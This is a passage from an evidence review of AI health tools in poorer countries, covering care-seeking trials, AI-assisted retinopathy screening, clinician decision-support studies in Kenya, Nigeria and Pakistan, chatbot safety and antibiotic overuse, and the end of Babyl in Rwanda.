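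Money and transport may matter too. A woman can save up and find a lift for a check-up she knows about weeks ahead, but not when she starts bleeding at night. Only 27% of the women in the trial could easily find 2,000 shillings (just under $20) if someone at home needed treatment, and about three in ten had no access to a motor vehicle to get to hospital.

### Why the two studies differ

In SAFEMOM, care-seeking was 26 points higher than the women had planned. In Kenya, PROMPTS raised care-seeking for danger signs by one to three points, depending on the sign. Much of the difference between these results is probably due to the comparison used, since SAFEMOM compared women with their own plans and PROMPTS compared them with women at other facilities. At facilities with PROMPTS, 56% of the women sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy, which would have looked like a large success without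 the comparison figure of 54% at the other facilities.

Ada may also have had a larger effect than PROMPTS because every woman in SAFEMOM had a symptom and wanted advice about it, while the Kenyan figures include thousands of healthy women. Another possible reason is that Ada gave women recommendations about their own symptoms when they asked, whereas most PROMPTS messages went to everyone at the same stage of pregnancy. Kenyan women could also text the helpdesk for personal advice. A Kenyan policy expert told NPR that one new mother learned this way that she should take her baby to a health facility, where it turned out to have jaundice. But the PROMPTS trial didn't compare women who wrote in about a symptom with similar women who couldn't.

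A trial of Ada would therefore probably find an effect between the Kenyan one and 26 points, which is a wide range.

### Immediate results in Rwanda

The best evidence that the timing of advice matters comes from eye clinics. Diabetes can damage the retina, and untreated damage can cause blindness. AI can detect the damage in a photograph within minutes, but patients still have to go to an eye clinic for treatment, and many never do.

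In the RAIDERS trial, staff used AI to screen more than 800 people at four diabetes clinics in Rwanda in 2021. They randomly assigned the 275 who needed a referral to two groups. One group got the AI result on the spot, in a colour-coded report. The other waited three to five days for a person to grade their eye photographs, then heard by text and phone call. Within 30 days, 70 of the 136 people with an immediate result (51.5%) had gone to the eye clinic, compared with 55 of the 139 who waited (39.6%).

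Healio's *AI improves diabetic retinopathy followup in underserved regions* (2023) reports that follow-up attendance rose by more than 30% among people given an immediate result. This is a relative increase; the difference was 12 percentage points. It was only just statistically significant, and would not have been if one more person in the immediate group had missed follow-up. Nearly half of that group still didn't attend.

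RAIDERS isolated the effect of timing better than most studies, because the AI decided who needed a referral in both groups. But the groups also received their results differently. People in one group were handed a report with clinic staff nearby, while people in the other got a text and a call, so the gain may have come partly from the conversation with staff. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a trial nearly nine times as large, with 2,364 people, that compares an immediate result with one that arrives after two to four weeks. People who get the immediate result also get counselling on the spot, so this trial won't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the conversation either.

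*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined RAIDERS with five other studies and found that people were 1.9 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening. That average is hard to use because the studies' results varied widely, only two studies were randomized, and four combined AI screening with other measures, such as phone calls or reminders. Gains tended to be largest where few people had attended before.

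In the earlier example of 1,000 women, 60% of those who got correct advice acted on it, and 176 ended up with good care. At the RAIDERS rates, about 151 would end up with good care if the advice came immediately and about 116 if it came days later. People in RAIDERS had already come to a clinic, and staff had told them about a finding in their own eyes. Someone reading a chatbot's advice at home might well be less likely to act on it.

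### Conditions for acting

Five conditions seem to make people more likely to act. In this table, "good" evidence means that several randomized trials agree, "fair" means one randomized trial with real limitations, and "weak" means surveys or comparisons without random assignment.

| Condition | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone follows up | Good | Nearly all of it concerns booked appointments |
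| The advice comes quickly | Fair | One small trial, with a borderline result |
| The next step is clear and personal | Fair | The trial took place in the United States |
| The patient can afford the journey | Weak | No trial has paired a tool with help to travel |
| Someone she trusts vouches for the tool | Weak | Mostly what people say they want |

The review *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* describes a randomized trial in rural China in which two automated text reminders in the week of an eye appointment raised attendance from 14.0% to 42.9%. This effect was far larger than that of faster results in Rwanda, and the reminders needed no AI, but over half of the patients who were sent them still did not attend. *From Algorithm to Care* reports that in New York, 51.8% of people with a patient navigator, who guides them through getting care, attended a first eye examination,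 compared with 38.1% of those without one.

Text reminders also appear to help mothers attend postnatal appointments. *Use of health communication materials by health-care providers for health education* includes a Nigerian study in which the share of women who missed these appointments fell from 42.8% to 21.3% after a hospital began texting reminders. The messages cost about nine cents for each extra woman who came. However, the study compared these women with women from an earlier period, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

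In all of these cases, the clinic knew who should come and when. A chatbot that advises a visit "within two days" has no appointment to remind anyone about. It could message the user on the third day to ask whether she went and, if not, why. In urgent cases, PROMPTS can do more, because a nurse can read a woman's earlier questions and phone her. A tool that booked the visit could draw on the evidence on reminders, but it needs a clinic that takes bookings.

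Apart from RAIDERS, the evidence that speed matters is mostly what patients say. In another Rwandan study, more than 63% preferred AI screening to human graders, according to Orbis, the eye charity that supplied the AI and ran both studies. Healio attributes this preference to the immediate result. Speed is the only condition that a phone tool meets almost automatically, which may be why developers stress it.

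Leigh and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 108 young people at an American diabetes centre. Of those whom AI screening had flagged for a possible eye problem, 64% went to an eye specialist, compared with 22% of a group given the usual advice that everyone with diabetes should have an eye test. The groups differed in more than the advice, because the first contained only people with a positive result. Still, a clear, personal finding, such as a photograph showing damage in your eye, is plainly a better reason to travel than general advice to get checked.

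PROMPTS also offers some support for clear instructions. Its messages told women to attend at least four check-ups in pregnancy. The average number of check-ups hardly changed, but slightly more women reached four. Measures that no message covered, such as the offer of cervical screening, didn't improve. The instruction to go to hospital with a danger sign was just as clear but had little measurable effect. A clear instruction probably helps most when the step is easy to take.

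A trial in Meru, Kenya, should show whether giving patients reasons to attend eye care makes them more likely to go. According to *Enhanced patient counselling and SMS reminder messages to improve access*, everyone referred gets a scripted talk and text reminders, but half get a fuller version that stresses the importance of eye care and the benefits of attending.

*From Algorithm to Care* compares two groups of people referred for possible glaucoma in Odisha, in eastern India. Of 1,958 people whom staff referred from one part of a hospital to another, 96.0% attended, compared with 58.2% of 261 people referred from screening in the community. People already in a hospital differ in many ways from people at a village screening, so distance can't explain the whole gap. Still, decades of research on the "three delays" (in seeking, reaching and receiving care) have documented that fares and distance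 stop people from getting care. Evidence is missing on how much more a health tool would achieve if patients also received a bus fare.

Nine in ten of the South African women in SAFEMOM lived within an hour of a health centre, and the Kenyan women in the PROMPTS trial lived 24 minutes from theirs on average. Both studies recruited women who could act on advice fairly easily, so their results probably overstate how much the same tools would help a woman who lives three hours' walk from a nurse.

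In the SAFEMOM phone survey, the 99 women could give up to two answers about what mattered most when they looked for medical information. A recommendation from a government clinic or hospital was the most common, with 37.0% of the answers, and 49 women named it first. Trustworthiness made up 17.4%, a recommendation from a private doctor 13.6%, and quick access 13.0%. Low cost and no cost together made up 14%, and recommendations from friends 5%.

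The clinic's endorsement probably works through trust, because a woman who can't check medical advice herself has to judge it by who stands behind it. These women also had good reason to favour government clinics. They had joined a government service, and a government day clinic was their most common answer when asked where they usually go with a medical problem. Where people avoid public clinics because nurses shout at them, the same endorsement could put them off.

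Evidence that endorsement changes behaviour comes mainly from Britain. *SMS text message reminders versus usual care for cervical screening attendance* cites randomized trials in which text reminders endorsed by a woman's family doctor raised attendance. But a reminder can work whoever sends it, so those trials don't show how much of the increase came from the doctor's name. MomConnect and PROMPTS both reach women through public clinics, but neither study compared this with offering the same service under a company's name. Researchers could test the effect of endorsement cheaply by sending all users identical advice to visit a clinic, using the health ministry's name for half of them and the developer's for the other half, and counting how many in each group arrive.

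## Whether the clinic visit improves health

A tool that sends a patient to a clinic helps her only if the clinic treats her well. The main reason to doubt that it will is an estimate by Kruk, Gage and colleagues, in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (2018), that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries are among people who had already reached care.

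### What the 60% counts

Kruk and colleagues compared death rates among patients with 61 conditions, from malaria to stroke, in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. They excluded deaths from illnesses that public health measures could have prevented. That left 8.6 million people who died in 2016 and would probably have survived with the care available in the rich countries. Of these, 5.0 million (58%) had used health care and 3.6 million had not.

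"Used" is defined loosely here. For childbirth, a woman counts as a user if a skilled attendant was present. For diabetes or high blood pressure, any visit to a health facility in the past year is enough, so the 5.0 million could include a man who went to a clinic once about a cough and never had his blood pressure taken. Someone who starts treatment and drops out also counts, because the team holds the health system responsible for keeping patients in care.

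The estimate also comes from a model, because few countries record whether a person who died had been to a clinic. The team combined estimated deaths with household surveys of clinic use, some of them from 2002–03, and filled the gaps with predictions. They also assumed how much deadlier each illness is without care. When they changed the main assumptions, the share stayed between about 57% and 66%.

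The share varies much more by place. In South Asia, 64% of deaths from treatable conditions were among people who had used care, but in West Africa the figure was 44%, and the regional figures for sub-Saharan Africa combine to 48%. So where clinicians are scarcest, about half of the people who die from these conditions never reached care, and a tool that gets them there can help more than one would expect from the 60% figure.

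The 60% is the share of deaths that occur among people who went to a clinic, not the share of visits that fail, and it can be that high even when going helps. Suppose that 1,000 people have a dangerous illness that good care would always cure. Of the 800 who go to a clinic, 3% die, and of the 200 who stay at home, 8% die. Clinic users then account for 24 of the 40 deaths, or 60%, even though going cut their risk by more than half. A tool that persuaded the other 200 to go would save 10 lives, while faultless care for the 800 who already go would save 24.

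Some clinics are too weak to deliver even the smaller gain. India's Janani Suraksha Yojana programme paid women to give birth in health facilities and increased facility births among more than 50 million women. According to research cited by Kruk and colleagues, the payments did not improve the survival of mothers or newborns. Many of the births were in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications. Cash motivates people more than a phone message does, so even a health app that referred patients perfectly could easily fail to improve their health.

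### A second opinion during the visit

If the problem is the quality of care, AI might do more good when clinicians use it than when patients do. The most thorough tests of that idea are two studies of AI Consult at Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult runs in the background, without the officer having to ask it anything. When the officer finishes one part of the patient's record and moves to the next, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own rules. It does this for the main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. An answer comes back in about three seconds. A green tick means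 no concerns, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer may open or ignore, and a red pop-up marks a serious concern that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. In a case that Korom and colleagues illustrate, an unnecessary antibiotic also triggered one, and the clinician removed the drug from the prescription. The patient never sees the alerts.

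The timing of the check mattered a good deal. Penda first ran it when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

### What happened to patients in the Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool, left 51 with the ordinary record system, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed unplanned care at a higher level, or if there was a lapse in care, such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Kenyan family doctors judged each event without knowing which group the patient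 was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

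The raw figures slightly favour the officers without the tool, and the adjusted ones favour those with it, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. Officers with AI Consult saw only 90 of the 675 patients at the Pipeline clinic, but 1,088 of the 1,489 at Zimmerman. If patients at some clinics do worse than at others, the raw comparison is partly a comparison of clinics, so adjusting is right. Still, the benefit appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance even then, so it is weak evidence.

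The safety findings were more reassuring about the tool than about how officers used it. The doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. They rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28%. During the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died. The reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult, but a trial this size could easily miss a rare harm.

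Agweyu and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of a clear benefit:

- Failures were rare, and the trial was large enough to detect only a halving of the rate, from 2% to 1%.
- Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so there was less to improve than at an ordinary public clinic.
- Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and may have shared what they learned.
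- Nobody pressed the officers to act on the alerts.
- Much of what decides whether a patient recovers happens outside the clinic.
- Fourteen days may be too short. High blood pressure that an officer misses, for instance, will rarely do visible harm in a fortnight.

These explanations are all plausible, but a short follow-up can't explain some of the trial's other results. Officers with AI Consult prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for officers without it. They started treatment for 17% of patients with newly found high blood pressure, compared with 24% for officers without it. Both differences could be due to chance, and neither suggests that the tool changed much for those patients.

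The written record did improve. Reviewers were considerably more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes as appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the gain may reflect better writing rather than better care. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the LLM cost to run.

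### Why fewer errors need not mean fewer failures

The earlier study of AI Consult, by Penda and OpenAI, looks much more impressive. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025, after Penda randomly gave the tool to half its officers. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing what the study was about. In the main period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

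OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis. When two of the doctors reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, so it doesn't undermine the result by itself. A bigger worry is that officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller record can make the same care look better.

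Patients reported similar recovery whether or not their clinical officers had AI Consult. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls.

The gap between the two studies' results arises mostly because treatment errors were far more common than treatment failures. Korom and colleagues' results imply that officers made a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. In the later trial, only about 2% of patients at Penda's clinics had a treatment failure. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. Avoiding seven errors in every 100 visits would then prevent about one failure in every 400 visits. An effect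 of that size is well within the range consistent with the trial's results, and detecting it would take well over 100,000 patients on the trial's own planning assumptions. The effect would be larger if AI Consult mainly caught the dangerous errors, but neither study can show whether it did.

Most errors do no visible damage because most patients in primary care get better anyway. Someone who takes an antibiotic for a cold recovers and may be pleased with the visit. Patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients who got only appropriate ones (12.3%). The harm from the antibiotic is wasted money and bacteria that resist treatment later, which a phone call after eight or fourteen days would not detect. Measures that rely on patients coming back can therefore miss bad care, and error counts can exaggerate how much bad care matters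 to the patient.

Alerts also have no effect if the officer ignores them. In the first month, officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as their colleagues, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Treatment errors fell by only 4% that month, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed a champion for the tool at each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits. The later trial added no such measures.

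One infant who arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had raised several red alerts advising the officer to check the child's breathing again and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the officer saw them, because red alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen early in the rollout.

### Four ways of judging the same care in Nigeria

Someone who reads notes afterwards knows only what the clinician wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem at two private clinics in Kano by also having a physician examine every patient (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*).

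Each of the 660 patients first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who train for three years and often run rural clinics without a doctor. The health worker wrote a care plan, sent it to an LLM for comments and then wrote a revised plan. A physician then did a separate examination and treated the patient, so neither plan affected the patient's care. The physician later rated both plans without being told which one was the revision. The team also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, and had senior academic physicians review the notes of 59 patients.

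The health workers liked the LLM. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of consultations they said it had helped them provide better care. The other judges were less sure:

| Judge and measure | Plan before LLM advice | Plan after LLM advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patient: plan contains an error | 64% | 63% |
| Academic physicians, 59 selected patients: plan contains an error | 63% | 48% |
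| Physicians who examined those same 59: plan contains an error | 93% | 90% |
| Laboratory tests: wrong treatment for the three conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Only the academics saw a clear improvement. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often prompted the health worker to act on it, and the academics gave more credit for that than the physicians who had met the patients did. The team had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority, but the sample reply they print opens with it.

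Either side could be right. The academics had more training and may have given proper weight to the risk of a stroke in ten years. The physicians in the clinic may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The 59 cases were not typical, because the team chose patients whose first plan looked harmful or whose rating had changed a lot.

The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, were mixed. After LLM advice, the health workers dropped 30 malaria tests, one of which would have come back positive. In that case the LLM had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug. The advice also led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more tests for urinary infection, and each group of added tests found one extra case. These tests cost about 50 cents, so they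 might be worth doing even for so few extra cases. But of the 49 patients whose blood showed anaemia, the revised plans would have tested only five.

The physicians tested only four of those 49 themselves, so they are an imperfect standard, and "no closer to the physician" isn't always a criticism. The study also took place in the dry season, when few people in Kano have malaria, so it provides little evidence about the months when a missed case is most likely.

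Abaluck and colleagues then looked at why the advice had so little effect. The LLM suggested nearly four changes per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have taken it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions but barely distinguished good ones from bad, since 58% of those they followed moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all suggestions. When the team gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

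### Written cases in Pakistan

A trial in Pakistan found a far larger effect, but it used written cases instead of patients. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. Graders gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

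The model was GPT-4o, and all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial. The training may matter, because a similar trial without it found almost no benefit from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 50 physicians in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. But those physicians were already doing well, and the Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve, so comparing the two trials can't show whether the training made the difference.

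In both trials, the model working alone outscored the doctors who used it, by an average of 11.5 points in Pakistan. The doctors still did better in 31% of the Pakistani cases. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, attributes this to danger signs and contextual details that the AI missed.

The trial is good evidence that an LLM can help a trained doctor reason about a well-described patient. But, as in other tests on written cases, someone had already questioned and examined the patient. In Kano, the health worker had to do that before the model could help. A 28-point gain on written cases is therefore compatible with almost no gain in a clinic, and neither result shows whether patients got better.

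### What this means for a patient on her own

None of these studies tested a tool that patients use by themselves, and the results carry over unevenly.

The Kenyan results provide little evidence on whether a tool for patients should send someone to a clinic, because every patient had already arrived at one when AI Consult was used. The clinics where it showed no clear benefit also had audits and onsite laboratories. Someone who would otherwise go to a drug seller has more to gain from good advice than a Penda patient has from a second opinion, so the Kenyan results don't imply that a tool for patients would be useless.

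The findings are more worrying for advice about drugs and tests. In Nairobi, about 4% of the red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, even though officers had examined the patient and recorded vital signs. Health workers in Kano with three years' training could hardly tell the helpful suggestions from the unhelpful ones. A patient with no training, who can't take her own blood pressure, would probably do no better. Newer models than GPT-4o should make fewer bad suggestions. That would help her more than it would help Penda, where officers were already disregarding good ones.

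The results are also a reason not to treat high marks for written answers as a health benefit. Rutunda and colleagues found that LLMs outscored Rwandan clinicians, but they did not follow any patients who acted on the answers. Similarly, the new diagnoses that women reported in SAFEMOM show that the women reached a clinician, but not that their treatment was right.

The value of a referral depends heavily on what counts as good care at the clinic. The example with invented rates for 1,000 women assumed that 70% of the 252 who went to a clinic got good care. If good care means a visit without a treatment error, the rate at Penda was about 43%, which would mean 108 of the 252 women got it. If it means no treatment failure within 14 days, the rate was 98%, which would mean 247 did. Penda is a well-run urban network, and a rural clinic that has run out of drugs could do much worse on either measure.

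A tool for patients might also improve the visit itself by telling them what to expect. In the Kenyan trial of PROMPTS, mothers at facilities that offered the service were somewhat more likely to say that a clinician had examined them after the birth, but none of the trial's six scores measured their health or their babies' health.

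## Whether better than nothing is good enough

Most defenders of AI health tools accept that the tools make mistakes. They argue that a flawed tool still helps someone who has no doctor or nurse to ask:

1. For many patients, the real alternative is no clinician.
2. The tool is better than that alternative.
3. Offering it does not make other care worse.
4. So it should be offered.

Saad and Yudkin make the most direct comparison between AI health tools and nothing, and Nahya Salim relied on the same comparison to argue for Ada's Swahili app. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* makes a similar case for advice about medicines in remote areas, but warns about people treating themselves without oversight.

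Critics mostly dispute the claim that the tool is better than nothing. *The generative illusion* (2025), an opinion article by three academics in India, warns that chatbots already work as a triage service in poorer countries and that confident wrong answers can delay care. *Solidarity or Segregation?* makes the same point about the United States, where people without a doctor may accept a warm, fluent chatbot as a substitute for one. Both articles describe plausible harms but do not measure them.

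Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the same money would not do more good elsewhere, a premise defenders seldom mention.

### What people do without the tool

People with no clinician nearby usually look for help elsewhere. In Bangladesh, over 80% of the population depends on village doctors and drug sellers with little or no training, according to *Antibiotic dispensing practices in community pharmacies*. For some people the alternative to an AI tool is no care at all, since many of the deaths Kruk and colleagues counted were among people who had not used health care.

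A drug seller is hard to compare with a chatbot. He may know less medicine, but he can see that a child is limp, and he has rehydration salts on the shelf. He also profits from what he sells, so he has a reason to recommend tablets to someone who needs only rest.

No trial seems to have compared a patient's chatbot with a drug seller. Researchers have instead compared tools with search engines, ordinary care or an older chatbot. Only four of 86 randomized trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026).

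### Risky answers in real conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides the best evidence on what people get from a chatbot at home. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their full chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini scored ChatGPT's replies for safety from 1 to 7. In about one conversation in five, at least one reply scored 3 or lower, which the researchers counted as high-risk. The share was 33–48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions, compared with 8–12% for general health information. Typical faults were unsafe drugs or doses, missing warnings, and failure to refer the user to a professional.

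Gemini then scored the replies again, this time with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast or lift weights is harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation, and ChatGPT often had that information in the user's history.

These figures measure risk as an LLM judged it. No clinician scored the replies, and nobody knows what the users did next. The counting rule also inflates the rate for long conversations, because one risky reply makes the whole conversation count as high-risk. If each reply had a 5% chance of being risky, a one-reply conversation would be high-risk 5% of the time and a five-reply conversation 23% of the time.

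The risky share rose with each generation of models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The newer models may have given worse advice, but people may also have asked them harder questions or talked to them for longer. The conversations end in February 2026, so they don't cover OpenAI's current models.

An AI tool with a high-risk rate of one in five could still do better than a drug seller. In a 2025 study by Do, Quan and colleagues, *Antibiotic dispensing without a prescription across community pharmacies*, people posing as patients with cold symptoms visited 352 pharmacies in Ho Chi Minh City, and 83% of the pharmacies sold them antibiotics.

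False reassurance does the most harm to people who would otherwise have gone to a clinic. A tool justified by the needs of people with no clinician can therefore harm users who have one, and the people most likely to own a smartphone are also more likely to live near a clinic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants found the study through an online crowdwork site, so they were probably among the people with both a smartphone and a clinic nearby.

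### Antibiotics without a prescription

Overusing antibiotics harms other people as well as the patient, because it breeds resistant bacteria. A tool that encourages overuse could therefore seem better than nothing to every user and still leave a country worse off.

Self-treatment is already common. In Dar es Salaam, *A point prevalence survey on antibiotic dispensing practices* found that two-thirds of 500 pharmacy customers got antibiotics without a prescription. In rural South Africa, 253 of the 465 patients interviewed for *Knowledge and attitudes towards antibiotics and antimicrobial resistance among patients* had received an antibiotic, but only 54 of them had a prescription.

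Milevska-Kostova (2026), in *AI in antimicrobial stewardship*, warns that chatbots could speed this up, and cites emerging evidence linking their use to antibiotic self-prescription. That evidence is one survey of university students in Lahore, and students who prefer to treat themselves may simply be more likely to use chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a 2024 study in which researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which its diagnosis was right. The result is worrying, but the test was small and the model is old.

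Medical chatbots could also reduce antibiotic use, because developers usually base them on clinical guidelines, which advise against antibiotics for colds. But patients may not want that advice. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chat transcripts about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in each pair made the same correct diagnosis, but one followed guidelines while the other offered antibiotics, an antidiarrhoeal drug or an injection, as local doctors often do. Most participants preferred the chatbot that overtreated.

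The researchers then showed another 100 people a version that gave the correct advice with a short explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold is not one. Preferences shifted towards the correct advice, among people with little schooling as well as graduates. Participants were judging imaginary patients, so the study doesn't show that a mother with a sick toddler would leave the shop without the drug. But the explanation is only a sentence long, and any developer could add it. A company competing for users has an incentive to let its chatbot overtreat, since the overtreating chatbot was more popular without an explanation.

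The net effect on antibiotic use depends on whether a chatbot sends more people to the drug shop or fewer, which nobody has measured. If 40 of 100 people with colds went to a shop, and shops sold antibiotics to 83% of them, as in Ho Chi Minh City, about 33 people would get antibiotics. That number would fall to about 25 if a chatbot persuaded ten of the 40 to stay at home, or rise to about 42 if it alarmed ten others into going.

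### Hiring and crowding

Critics worry that a government with a popular health app will feel less pressure to hire nurses. According to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* treats the popularity of chatbots as a sign that access to care is failing. A minister could instead present it as proof that the gap in care has closed.

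A shortage of money gives governments a motive to accept AI tools that are only better than nothing. The Borgen Project's *AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study* cites a World Bank analysis that puts the cost of universal health coverage in low-income countries at about $60 per person a year, while governments and donors together spend about $17. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) notes that the programme came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency.

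One reply is that the tools cost too little to compete with salaries. At Jacaranda Health's price of 74 cents a woman, PROMPTS would cost about $520,000 for 700,000 users. If a nurse cost $5,000 a year, an invented figure, that money would hire about 100 nurses, or one for every 6,700 women. This also partly answers the question of whether the money would do more good elsewhere. It doesn't answer the political worry, because a minister can cite even a cheap app as a reason not to hire. Nobody appears to have tracked hiring before and after a country adopted such a tool. Funders say they don't intend any substitution. The Gates Foundation has stressed that AI will support health workers, not replace them, Nairametrics (2026) reports, but the foundation doesn't set ministries' staffing budgets.

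The opposite worry is that false alarms, such as those from Nivi's chatbot, will send too many people to clinics that are already full. Tools can also reduce clinics' work by dealing with minor complaints. In MobiHealthNews' *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government*, Rwanda's health minister predicted that Babyl, the country's national telephone doctor service, would free staff for serious cases and reduce self-medication.

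In *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), health centre staff describe both effects. Babyl spared them some simple consultations. But its patients still came to collect medicines, which were sometimes out of stock, and staff couldn't see what the telephone doctor had prescribed or why. Shared records would fix much of that lack of information, but not the drug shortages, which existed before Babyl.

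### Privacy on shared phones and foreign servers

In the same Rwandan study, 62.5% of women in the focus groups shared a phone, compared with 27.4% of men. Only 16% of all participants did not own a phone, so many owners must have shared theirs. Sharing a phone lets relatives read the owner's questions.

However, women in the study often named privacy as a reason to use Babyl. One said, "I can get advice without anyone knowing my problem." Her alternative was a waiting room full of neighbours. Whether a phone is more private than a clinic depends on who else uses the phone. Developers can help by offering a PIN, messages that delete themselves, or voice calls that leave no text.

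Shared phones also make it harder to improve the safety of the advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recommend that chatbots check each reply against stored information about the user. On a family phone, that information may describe a 45-year-old man with back pain when the person asking is his pregnant daughter. The chatbot would need to ask who the question is about before relying on its records.

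Storing health data abroad also risks what Ahmed and Othman, in a 2026 commentary, call "data colonialism", in which large technology companies take health data from poorer countries and share little of the benefit. Storing the data locally, or signing a contract that forbids other uses of it, would partly address this. Neither helps someone who types her symptoms into a general chatbot, where the only contract is the company's terms of use.

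### How Babyl ended

A country that depends on a foreign company for health care can lose the service if the company fails, as Rwanda did with Babyl. The British firm Babylon Health launched it in 2016 and later signed a ten-year agreement with the government. Patients registered by phone, a chatbot helped to sort their complaints, and nurses and doctors then called them and sent prescriptions by text. By the end of 2022, Babyl had 2.8 million users, about a fifth of the population, and gave some 4,000 consultations a day, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*.

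Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Matters*, trained local people in Rwanda to act out malaria or a respiratory infection, then sent them on 1,461 visits to health facilities and 1,071 telephone consultations with Babyl. Babyl's clinicians handled malaria as well as those at the facilities, and were almost 30 percentage points more likely to manage the respiratory infection correctly. Patients using Babyl also waited over an hour less and paid less. Asking for an unneeded antibiotic made clinicians more likely to prescribe it in person, but not by phone. Babyl's clinicians were human, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots. It does show that the fair comparison for a remote service in Rwanda was a working health centre rather than no care.

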